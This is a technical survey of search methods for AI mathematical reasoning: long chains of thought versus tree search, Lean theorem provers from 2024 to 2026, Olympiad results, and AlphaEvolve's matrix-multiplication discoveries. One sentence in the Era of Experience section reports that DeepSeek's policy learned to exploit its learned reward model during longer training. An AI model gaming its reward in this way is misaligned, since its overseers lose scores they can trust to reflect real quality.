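A long chain of thought can partly replace a tree search. Within one text, the model can try an approach, find a contradiction, go back and use what the failed attempt revealed. On 366 problems from 2024 math competitions, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of thinking, using more on hard problems than on easy ones. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking the most common answer from 16 GPT-4o attempts used more tokens in total than R1 did, but barely raised GPT-4o's score.

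A single chain of reasoning can still get stuck on a wrong idea. When R1 attempted each 2024 AIME problem 64 times, at least one attempt was correct for 90.0% of the problems, about ten points above its score with a single attempt. DeepSeek therefore suggests that voting or MCTS could complement long reasoning.

### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

DeepSeek had tried the AlphaZero method first. The researchers prompted a model to mark off its reasoning steps and used a tree search, guided by an already trained value model, to find answers. They trained both the policy and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the process. They report no scores for this experiment but give two reasons why it did not scale.

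The first obstacle to tree search over text is the number of possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 30-token step has $10^{150}$ possible wordings. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try at each node, and the search then got stuck in local optima. Searching below a node cannot recover a step that was never sampled there. AlphaProof samples more tactics as it returns to a node, and Lean shows when two tactics lead to the same goal. Ordinary text has no such test, so a search can use up its few continuations on different wordings of the same idea.

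The second reason is that the value model steers every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the policy learns from. Unlike a Go position or a Lean goal, a half-written solution in English has no exact state, and the policy may still revise it.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured this effect with a 7-billion-parameter model and a *process reward model*, a network that scores each step of a solution. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Across 23 mathematics benchmarks, the simplest method, which writes eight solutions and keeps the one with the best final score, averaged 72.7%. MCTS averaged 71.2%, which was not significantly different, and generated considerably more text. Best-first search,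 which GPT-f had used for proofs, averaged 46.0%. At least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the process reward model sometimes scored a wrong solution above a correct one. The experiment used only one pair of models, neither of which learned from the search.

DeepSeek concluded that Monte Carlo tree search can help a trained model when paired with a good value model, but that repeatedly improving a model through its own searches remained a challenge.

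### Where tree search did help

Two other teams did improve models this way. In *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024), Chen, Liao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 15,000 questions with known answers but no worked solutions. In their search, each node is a partial solution and each move adds a step, which may include Python code. A correct final answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. The value network is one extra layer on the language model.

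The search picks steps by PUCT, with the geometric mean of a step's token probabilities as its prior. A 30-token step in which each token has a probability of 0.8 therefore gets a prior of 0.8 instead of the product of those probabilities, about 0.001. Each of three rounds consisted of building ten trees per question, training the policy on sampled correct solutions, and training the value network on both correct and incorrect ones.

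The original model solved 33.2% of the problems in the MATH collection when given two examples in the prompt. The table shows the trained model's results with different ways of producing an answer.

| Method | MATH problems solved | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, most probable text | 53.6% | 1.6 |
| Vote among five solutions | 61.8% | 2.9 |
| Beam search keeping three partial solutions | 66.3% | 2.3 |
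| MCTS, 40 simulations | 64.0% | 10.1 |

Most of the improvement came from training. During testing, MCTS beat a vote among five solutions by about two points but took more than three times as long. Beam search with the same value network, but without MCTS's repeated visits, did better than MCTS in less than a quarter of the time. These figures don't show how much the model would have learned from ordinary samples with correct answers, without tree search.

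In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used small models at Microsoft. The policy model writes each step as an explanation with Python code, which the system runs to check the step. This check is weaker than Lean's because code can run without error and still compute the wrong thing. A process reward model guides the search. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that four rounds of training on 747,000 problems brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on the AIME. o1-preview, the early version of o1, had scored 85.5% and 44.6% with one attempt per problem.

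A model of the same size as rStar-Math does about as well without tree search. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, and the fine-tuned model scored 92.8% on 500 MATH problems and 55.5% on the AIME with one attempt per problem. However, it learned from a far larger model, whereas rStar-Math had no stronger teacher.

These successes don't contradict DeepSeek's account. AlphaMath's trees were at most eight steps deep, its problems had short solutions, and both projects used small models with a lot of room to improve. DeepSeek had difficulty when it tried to scale up the training. Another small-model system, rStar, doesn't use a value model. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), it gives a second language model part of a solution to finish and treats the solution as reliable if the two models agree.

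### Comparisons at equal computation

Most comparisons of tree search with simple sampling at equal computation use models that have already finished training. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) gives every method the same number of tokens. One form of MCTS tracks the remaining budget, exploring widely at first and then finishing the best solutions, and it beat the strongest sampling methods. Another form, which had worked best elsewhere with richer feedback and more computation, did worse than simply sampling repeatedly.

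More search can lower accuracy. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), the accuracy of an AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, stopped improving as the token budget grew and then fell. The paper proposes fixing this with Gumbel sampling and *sequential halving*, two techniques from earlier work on planning. Sequential halving divides the search budget into equal rounds and drops the weaker half of the candidates after each. With eight candidates and 240 simulations, for example, each candidate gets ten simulations in the first round, the best four get 20 each in the second, and the last two get 40 each in the third. With these changes, accuracy kept rising with the budget.

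*DeepSearch* (2025), which uses MCTS during reinforcement learning with checked answers, comes closest to comparing training with and without tree search. It reports an average of 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, a record for models with 1.5 billion parameters, with 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours. No published experiment seems to have trained the same large model with and without a tree on the same total computation. DeepSeek's failure and the successes on small models therefore leave open which method would work better at scale.

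### The Era of Experience

The success of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also revived a broader argument about where AI's abilities will come from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that agents' own experience will replace human data as the main source of progress (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They claim that models have nearly used up the best human data in mathematics, coding and science, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems and discoveries. In their account, an agent that acts and observes the consequences produces new data, which improves as the agent does.

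"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, gives AlphaProof as an example of learning from experience. According to the paper, AlphaProof began with around a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. The paper also cites DeepSeek's finding that a model can develop its own problem-solving strategies when given the right incentives.

Silver and Sutton want rewards based on an action's consequences. For example, a person can report whether a cake tasted good instead of judging the recipe. They argue that if an expert judges an action before anyone has seen its results, the agent cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates.

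They concede that agents like AlphaZero never moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended real-world problems. They answer that the world is full of measurable signals, such as exam results, heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a material. A neural network could combine these into a reward that suits a user's goal, and the user's feedback could correct it over time. Silver has since left DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

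The best objection is that few of these signals work as checkers. A heart rate changes slowly and for many reasons, whereas R1-Zero's training needed millions of quick, reliable scores. DeepSeek's own experience supports the objection in several ways:

- For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek had to use a learned reward model. With longer training the policy found ways to exploit it, so the final stage used such rewards in only 400 of its 1,700 steps.
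- DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it is hard to tell whether a proof in ordinary language is correct.
- Software projects have tests, but running them takes so long that DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to them on a large scale.
- The gains did not spread everywhere. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, was 58.6% for the starting model and 46.6% for R1-Zero.

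The evidence for Silver and Sutton's view comes from games, formal proofs and problems with known answers, and they offer no results for the health and education assistants they describe. Even AlphaProof's hundred million proofs depended on problems written by people. But DeepSeek had trouble with particular reward models, which doesn't rule out better learned rewards.

The two sides agree about tasks that have a good checker. DeepSeek expects machines to surpass people at any such task, however hard it is for humans. In mathematics, Lean can check the proofs that DeepSeek had to leave out, and whole-proof provers, which write a complete Lean proof as text, are trained in much the same way.

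## Lean provers after AlphaProof, 2024 to 2026

Whole-proof Lean provers write the entire proof before Lean checks it, while step-level provers, such as AlphaProof, get Lean's response after every tactic. Both kinds improved quickly in 2025. By the end of that year, Seed-Prover 1.5, one of the strongest provers, was using an intermediate approach, writing and checking one lemma at a time.

### What each kind of prover has to do

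A whole-proof prover is easier to build, because any language model that can write Lean can attempt the task. A step-level prover needs training data split into single steps, a fast connection to Lean and a program to run the search. However, as Kripner and Straka point out, a whole-proof prover has to predict how each line changes the proof state. In the earlier proof that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, a step-level prover is given the goal that remains after `rw [ih]` and only has to choose `ring` to close it. A whole-proof prover has to predict that goal, and a wrong prediction usually makes the proof fail.

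With extra time, a tree search can continue from goals it has already reached, but a simple whole-proof prover can only write another proof from the beginning.

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, released in 2024, combined whole-proof generation with tree search. Its model writes a complete proof, and Lean checks how much of it is valid. The valid part becomes a path in a tree, and RMaxTS, a form of MCTS, chooses the point from which the model writes next. The search has no value network and instead rewards proof attempts that reach states new to the tree.

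*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) lists this 7-billion-parameter model as solving 48.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 whole proofs per problem and no tree search, and 55.0% with 3,200 search expansions. The search had a far larger budget, so these figures don't show that it was more efficient.

### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

DeepSeek dropped the tree search in its next version, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025). DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, broke each theorem into smaller statements. Once the prover had proved these, DeepSeek combined the proofs with V3's reasoning to form a chain of thought. The new model was trained first on these chains and then with reinforcement learning.

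A short example shows what such a split looks like in Lean:

```lean
theorem six_dvd (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := sorry
  omega
```

`sorry` stands for a missing proof, so Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the two lemmas before anyone has proved them. Each lemma is a separate, easier problem that the prover can solve by checking the possible remainders of $n$. In an AND–OR tree, this sketch would be a single move that leaves two subgoals. The model chooses the subgoals as part of a plan for the whole proof, whereas a step-level prover discovers them one tactic at a time.

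The largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, solved 88.9% of miniF2F but only 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates.

Two other whole-proof provers appeared in the same year. Kimina-Prover was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before writing Lean, much as DeepSeek-R1 was trained to reason before giving numerical answers. The project also published the formal statements on which Kripner and Straka later trained NanoProof. Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained on synthetic problems of increasing difficulty and learned to revise its proofs using Lean's error messages.

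| Prover | Parameters | miniF2F, 32 attempts | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | 75.6% | 9 of 660 (32 attempts) |
| Kimina-Prover | 7 billion | 78.3% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | 84.6% | 25 of 660 (32 attempts) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 88.1% | 86 of 660 (64 attempts) |

Most whole-proof provers, like DeepSeek-R1, learn from a single reward for the entire text. Kim and Yun used Lean to find the first tactic that causes an error, and gave the tactics before it a better reward than those from the error onwards. Lean's check of each step is exact, unlike a process reward model's estimate. With 64 attempts, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter prover called STP-Lean from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, the score hardly changed, going from 19.1% to 19.0%.

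### Seed-Prover and the move to lemma-level agents

In July 2025 ByteDance published Seed-Prover, which solved 99.6% of the miniF2F benchmark, according to Kripner and Straka. The system writes a proof as a series of lemmas and keeps revising it in response to the errors Lean reports.

*Seed-Prover* (2025) reports results for light, medium and heavy settings, which use increasing amounts of computation. On PutnamBench, the light setting solved 201 of 657 problems, and running the medium setting on the rest raised the total to 331. The system also proved 121 of 155 past Olympiad problems, including 47 of the 55 easiest and 27 of the 44 hardest. Combinatorics was its weak point, as it had been for AlphaProof.

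Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seed-Prover 1.5* that step-level provers consult Lean too often and whole-proof provers too rarely. Their model is an agent that decides when to consult Lean. It can submit a single lemma for checking, search Lean's library for a useful theorem, or run Python to test an idea numerically. The system stores every lemma that Lean accepts so the model can reuse it. One attempt can contain up to 64,000 tokens and 28 tool calls.

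ByteDance trained this agent with a reward of 1 for a verified proof and −1 otherwise. Before training, the team removed statements that the model already proved reliably or could not prove under any prompt. AlphaProof's matchmaker also concentrates on statements of intermediate difficulty. During training, the share of successful attempts rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. The agent also relied less on library search, which suggests that it had memorised some of the theorems.

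For harder problems, ByteDance adds two models to the agent. One writes a proof in ordinary language, and the other turns it into a Lean sketch with unproved lemmas, like the one above. The agent then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the sketch model revises the plan. If it can do neither, the system writes a new ordinary-language proof and a new sketch for that lemma alone, and it can repeat this process down to four levels. If the problem is still unsolved, the search starts again with all the lemmas already proved.

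This is an AND–OR search in which each move is a sketch, or plan, of a proof. During training, a language model serves as the counterpart to the value network, grading each sketch on whether its lemmas are true and easier than the original theorem. A sketch with a false lemma gets −1 however well it is built. The grader writes out its reasoning before giving a grade, whereas AlphaProof's value network outputs a number in one pass.

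The table compares results on PutnamBench. H20 is a graphics chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Hilbert pairs a general language model with a specialised Lean prover, and Aleph Prover is another agent that calls tools.

| Prover | Computation per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover, medium setting | 18 H20-days | 50.4% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, agent alone | 8 attempts of up to 8 rounds | 54.4% |
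| AlphaProof | 500 TPU-days | 56.1% |
| Hilbert | 1,840 attempts on average | 70.0% |
| Aleph Prover | 1,834 tool calls on average | 75.8% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 10 H20-days | 87.9% |

The full Seed-Prover 1.5 system solved far more problems than AlphaProof while using a fiftieth as many chip-days per problem, on slower chips. These figures exclude training, and Seed-Prover 1.5 started from a large language model that had already taken a great deal of computation to train. The number of problems solved grew roughly with the logarithm of the computation, and a few solutions took more than two days to find.

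Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 80 of 100 problems at the level of a graduate course, but only 33 of 100 at the level of a doctoral examination or beyond. Its developers attribute the lower score to the greater complexity of the harder problems and to gaps in Lean's library.

### Best-first search without a value network

Another ByteDance team asked how much of AlphaZero's search a step-level prover needs. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, used a 7-billion-parameter policy network with neither a value network nor visit counts. Like GPT-f's first version, their best-first search scores each proof state by the probabilities of the tactics leading to it, but it can also adjust for length:

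$$\text{score}(s_L) = \frac{1}{L^{\alpha}}\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\log p(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tactics leading to the state, and $p(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave each one. When $\alpha = 0$, the search expands the most probable path first, which puts long proofs at a disadvantage. For example, a path of two tactics with probability 0.3 each scores −2.41 and a path of six with probability 0.6 each scores −3.06, so the search expands the short path. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the scores are −1.70 and −1.25, and it expands the long one.

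The team trained the prover by expert iteration on about 900,000 formal statements. In each round, they first discarded every statement the model could prove using only its most probable tactics, so that the new training data came from harder theorems. They also trained the model to prefer a tactic from a finished proof over one that had caused an error at the same point.

The next table gives scores on miniF2F. The third column is the largest number of tactics each prover could generate per problem. Xin and colleagues estimated the figure for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 by converting its whole proofs into tactics.

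| Prover | Search and value network | Tactics, at most | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MCTS, no value network | 204,800 | 63.5% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Best-first, value network | 4,915,200 | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | Best-first, value network | 1,920,000 | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover, 64 passes | Best-first, no value network | 76,800 | 65.0% |
| BFS-Prover, 2,048 passes | Best-first, no value network | 2,457,600 | 70.8% |

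BFS-Prover matched DeepSeek's tree search with well under half as many tactics. It also beat two provers with value networks, which need an extra network call for every state. However, the provers had different base models and training data, so the search rule may not explain the difference. Unlike AlphaProof, none of the systems in the table paired MCTS with a trained value network. BFS-Prover also keeps all open goals together in one state instead of splitting them in an AND–OR tree. Kripner and Straka therefore consider it an open question whether the finding applies to AlphaProof's kind of search.

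Increasing the number of passes 32-fold raised BFS-Prover's score by only six points. Its successor, BFS-Prover-V2, reached 86.1% with a 32-billion-parameter model, and 95.1% when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, planned the proofs.

### Aristotle's graph search

Aristotle, a prover from the American company Harmonic, uses the AlphaZero method at a larger scale. According to the Harmonic Team (2025), a single language model with more than 200 billion parameters serves as both its policy and value network.

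Aristotle searches a graph instead of a tree, so it stores a goal only once when it recognises that several paths lead to it. If a goal needs ten rewrites that don't affect one another, they can be done in any order, and a tree of all the possible sequences has nearly ten million nodes. Those nodes contain only 1,024 different goals, one for each set of rewrites already made.

The rest of the search resembles AlphaProof's, with changes that suit a large language model:

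- A single move can contain several tactics, along with comments in ordinary language. Before writing each move, the model reasons in a hidden chain of thought whose length it adjusts to the goal.
- The prior in PUCT is the share of samples that produced a move. The probability of the text would unfairly penalise moves that have many equivalent wordings.
- For every state with a single goal, the search can also try to prove the opposite. If it succeeds, it abandons that state.

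The comments matter because the hidden reasoning disappears after each move. Harmonic forced the model to write comments early in training, but later the model wrote them everywhere without being forced because they helped it find proofs.

Like Seed-Prover 1.5, Aristotle plans a proof as a series of lemmas. A language model writes an informal proof, divides it into small lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. The graph search then tries to prove each lemma and finally the theorem, using the lemmas it has already proved. If the theorem remains unproved, the language model revises the plan using a list of the proved and unproved lemmas.

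Aristotle also keeps training while it works on a problem. AlphaProof trains on variants of the problem that it generates, while Aristotle trains on its own search attempts at the theorem and its lemmas. A technique learned for a lemma in one plan can then help with a lemma in another. Harmonic found that the retrained model solved difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget.

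### The Olympiads of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, four AI systems solved the first five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Two of them, Aristotle and Seed-Prover, used Lean for the four non-geometry problems and a specialised solver for the geometry problem. The other two, an OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think tuned for mathematics, wrote their proofs in ordinary language for human judges, and both scored 35 of 42 points. No system solved Problem 6, which many people considered the hardest.

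Seed-Prover needed its heavy setting for three of the five problems it solved. Seed-Prover 1.5 later solved the same five with about as much computation as Seed-Prover's medium setting. It took 16.5 hours on Problem 1, one to eight hours on each of the other three non-geometry problems, and about 36 seconds on the geometry problem.

Aristotle's work on Problem 4, about an infinite sequence of whole numbers, shows how formalising a proof in Lean can correct its errors. One of Aristotle's informal proofs used the word "decreasing" for three different properties and claimed that the sequence would become strictly decreasing and then eventually constant. That is impossible, because a strictly decreasing sequence never repeats a value. When Aristotle formalised the argument, it kept the main idea and repaired the mistake. Without a formal proof, a human judge would have had to notice the error.

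This is Harmonic's main argument for formal proof, since checking a complicated proof in ordinary language can be almost as hard as finding one. But someone has to state the problem in Lean first, and Harmonic's team did this by hand. Formal provers also lagged behind models that write proofs in ordinary language. *Seed-Prover 1.5* notes that one such model, DeepSeekMath-V2, came close to a perfect score on the 2024 Putnam competition, while AlphaProof solved 56% of PutnamBench, whose problems are easier on average. In December 2025, Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 of the 12 problems from that year's Putnam competition in Lean within nine hours.

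AI models closed the remaining gap to a perfect Olympiad score in July 2026. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a language model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, had earned all 42 points. The Bahraini newspaper Al Bilad (2026) reported in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتفوق في أولمبياد الرياضيات الدولي لأول مرة* that a model from Huawei also got full marks. The best AI score therefore rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026.

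### Two open rebuilds of AlphaProof

NanoProof and REAP, the two open systems that follow AlphaProof's design, are small enough for other groups to study. Kripner and Straka released NanoProof with its code, data and weights. They trained its one-billion-parameter network from scratch on four A100 chips for 16 hours, followed by 45 hours of reinforcement learning on four AMD chips. They estimate that AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much computation in total, or 17,000 times as much in its main reinforcement-learning run alone. NanoProof scored 50.8% on miniF2F, compared with 41.3% for ABEL, an extension of HyperTree Proof Search that used seven times as much computation. NanoProof can't yet solve Olympiad or Putnam problems.

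Wang and colleagues built REAP on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it with reinforcement learning for 60 A100-days. REAP solved 79.9% of miniF2F in 32 attempts, and 21 of 660 PutnamBench problems. A second network, with 8 billion parameters, picks eight library theorems that may help with each goal. When Lean's rule-based selectors replaced this network, REAP solved 185 or 165 of the 244 miniF2F problems, depending on the selector, down from 195. Without the value network, it solved only two fewer than 195.

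REAP records every step of its searches, so Wang and colleagues could see how training changed the searches. The table covers the 151 miniF2F problems that the prover could solve at all three points.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After four stages | After five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps in a proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Proofs with a single step | 23.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
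| Average number of nodes in the search tree | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |

Some of this improvement is better planning. One test problem asks for a proof that the sum of the first n cubes equals the square of the sum of the first n natural numbers. After four stages, the prover found a proof that used dozens of algebraic rearrangements and a second induction. After five, it used one induction, applied the induction hypothesis at once, replaced the sum with its formula, and finished by treating even and odd numbers separately. Between the fourth and fifth stages, the share of steps that introduce an intermediate claim also rose from 15.9% to 35.3%.

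The rest comes from the longer tactics that REAP learned to write. A network that proves half of these theorems in one step is nearly a whole-proof prover. Seed-Prover 1.5 moved in the opposite direction, from whole proofs to single lemmas.

BFS-Prover's proofs grew longer with training, from an average of 10.2 tactics in an early round to 16.7 in a later one. Its training did not penalize each tactic, and each round covered harder theorems, whereas REAP's figures compare proofs of the same theorems.

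### Tree search and whole proofs at equal computation

Nobody has yet trained a step-level and a whole-proof prover from the same starting model with the same total computation, and Kripner and Straka call the comparison an open question. Published scores are a poor substitute because an "attempt" is one piece of text for a whole-proof prover but a search of up to 8,192 simulations for REAP.

The closest comparison is between REAP and the smallest Kimina-Prover, which also has 1.7 billion parameters. With 32 attempts each, REAP solved 79.9% of miniF2F and Kimina-Prover 76.6%. When Wang and colleagues cut REAP's searches to 512 simulations, a sixteenth of the original number, it solved 77.05%, only seven fewer problems. REAP also had help from a larger network that picks theorems. Pythagoras-Prover, a somewhat bigger model with 4 billion parameters that writes whole proofs, reached 86.1%,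 which suggests that model size and training data matter more on this test than whether a model writes proofs step by step or all at once.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) made a more controlled comparison in software verification, where the task is to write a program and prove in Lean that it meets its specification. Yao tested general language models in a plain agentic loop, in which the model writes an attempt, reads Lean's errors and revises. With up to 50 calls per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 tasks.

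Yao then added two forms of tree search directed by a language model. One branched from partly finished proofs, and the other from an agent's whole working history, including failed attempts. The second form solved more of the moderately difficult tasks than the plain loop and used fewer tokens. The plain loop still did better on the hardest tasks, apparently because those tasks benefit from long, uninterrupted work on one approach.

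## AlphaEvolve: program evolution with stronger models, 2025 to 2026

The language models that strengthened Lean provers in 2025 also strengthened program search. That May, DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which keeps FunSearch's loop, in which a language model rewrites the best programs found so far and a scoring program tests the results. AlphaEvolve uses much stronger models and lets them change whole files of code instead of one short function. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems as follows.

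| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score one program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips in parallel |
| Programs needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small; larger ones did not help | The best available; stronger ones help |
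| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their scores, instructions and background |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

FunSearch needed millions of programs, so each one had to run quickly. Because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, it can use around 100 hours of computation to score a single program, as long as the work is split across many machines.

### One iteration

The user supplies a working program, which can be crude, and a function called `evaluate` that runs it and returns one or more scores. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and the rest stays fixed, like FunSearch's skeleton.

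Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains an image classifier. AlphaEvolve picks one stored program as the parent and others as inspiration. The parent's classifier has 86.2% accuracy, and the classifier from one of the others has 79.6%. AlphaEvolve then prompts a language model for a new idea to improve the parent. The prompt contains the code and scores of both programs, task instructions, and any background the user has added, such as equations or research papers.

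The model replies with a short explanation and a list of edits. Each edit has two parts: a passage to find in the parent, copied exactly, and a passage to put in its place. One edit finds

```python
return optax.adam(learning_rate)
```

and replaces it with

```python
return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
```

which switches to an optimiser that also keeps the network's weights small. Another edit expands the network from three blocks of layers to six. AlphaEvolve makes the edits in a copy of the parent, trains and scores the new classifier, and stores it in the database. With edits like these, a model can change three lines of a long program without writing out the rest.

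AlphaEvolve scores programs in stages. It first runs a new program on small or easy tests, and moves on to tests that take more computation only if the program does well. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as how simple a program is. Using several scores often improves results even when only one matters. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs which do well on different measures tend to work in different ways, which gives the model more varied examples.

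The database combines FunSearch's islands with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, such as each length, instead of only the best overall. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, generates most of the ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally generates a better one. The models also write new prompt instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database. In their own tests on matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they removed the evolution, the background information, the evolving instructions, the whole-file edits or the stronger model. As in FunSearch, the models' weights never change.

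### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaTensor built its matrix-multiplication algorithms one term at a time, as moves in a game. An older approach fixes the number of terms at the start, fills their vectors with random numbers, and adjusts them all together, using gradient descent to shrink the difference between the sum of the terms and the target tensor. This often gets close to a solution without reaching an exact one.

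Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve improve a standard program of this kind. They scored each version by running it from many random starting points on several matrix shapes. For each shape, they recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and the share of starting points that reached that number. The second score can improve even when the first does not.

After 15 successful changes, the program had a different optimiser, random noise in several places, a penalty on large values and a penalty on entries far from a whole or half number. The weight of this last penalty starts at zero and grows, so the search explores freely at first and moves towards exact values later. The evaluator then rounds every entry to the nearest whole or half number, so a correct algorithm has no numerical error.

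The evolved programs beat the best known results for 14 matrix shapes. The table lists four of these and two shapes where AlphaEvolve matched the record.

| Matrices | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 (complex coefficients) |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 (complex coefficients) |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 62 | 61 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

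The 4×4 result attracted the most attention because Strassen's 49 multiplications had been the record for real and complex numbers since 1969. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method works only modulo 2. Applied recursively five times, the new method multiplies two 1,024×1,024 matrices with about 255 million multiplications instead of Strassen's 282 million.

Methods with 48 multiplications already existed, but they could not be used this way. One follows from a trick that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968:

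$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = (a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1) - a_1a_2 - b_1b_2$$

The product $a_1a_2$ depends only on a row of $A$, and $b_1b_2$ only on a column of $B$, so a program can compute each once and reuse it. For 4×4 matrices, the 16 entries of the result need two mixed products each, and the four rows and four columns need two products each, for a total of $32 + 8 + 8 = 48$ multiplications. But expanding the right-hand side gives $b_2a_2$ where the left has $a_2b_2$. These are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices, so the trick fails when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Novikov and colleagues mention such methods in a footnote and exclude them for this reason.

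AlphaEvolve may not have been first, even among methods that work on blocks. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that an earlier paper had announced a similar result.

### What followed the 48

Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers within weeks. For any invertible matrices $U$, $V$ and $W$,

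$$AB = U\left[(U^{-1}AV)(V^{-1}BW)\right]W^{-1}.$$

Using an algorithm for the product in brackets therefore gives another algorithm for $AB$, with the same number of multiplications but different coefficients. They found $U$, $V$ and $W$ that turn every coefficient of AlphaEvolve's algorithm into a fraction. The new version works in any number system that allows division by 2. According to *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026), no transformation of this kind can make all the coefficients whole numbers.

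The first fractional version needed 315 additions and scalings alongside its 48 multiplications, so it multiplies $n \times n$ matrices in about $10.84\,n^{2.7925}$ operations. A common variant of Strassen's algorithm takes about $6\,n^{2.8074}$. By these leading terms, the new method uses fewer operations only for matrices with more than $10^{17}$ rows. In October 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) cut the 315 operations to 204, which lowers the leading constant from 10.84 to 7.375 and the break-even size to about a million rows. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives another variant with smaller rounding errors.

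Random walks on flip graphs, which had matched most of AlphaTensor's results, also kept producing records. In June 2026 *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) reported improvements for 207 matrix shapes. The search used flips along with steps that change a scheme's dimensions and a known way of combining small schemes. The record for 3×3 matrices was still 23 multiplications in November 2026, but researchers have reduced the number of additions. The papers cited in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) bring it down from 60 to 52.

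For very large matrices, the exponent $\omega$ describes how fast the minimum number of operations needed to multiply them grows with their size. For forty years, the best upper bounds on $\omega$ came from the *laser method*, which designs algorithms indirectly and requires solving a large numerical optimisation problem. Any solution that meets the constraints proves an upper bound. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, rewrote this problem so that gradient descent could solve it on parallel hardware. This let them use a more detailed version with 7 million parameters instead of 25,000, which lowered the bound from 2.371339 by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimisation code, which brought the bound to 2.371177. The total reduction was only 0.000162, and AlphaEvolve contributed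 about 40% of it.

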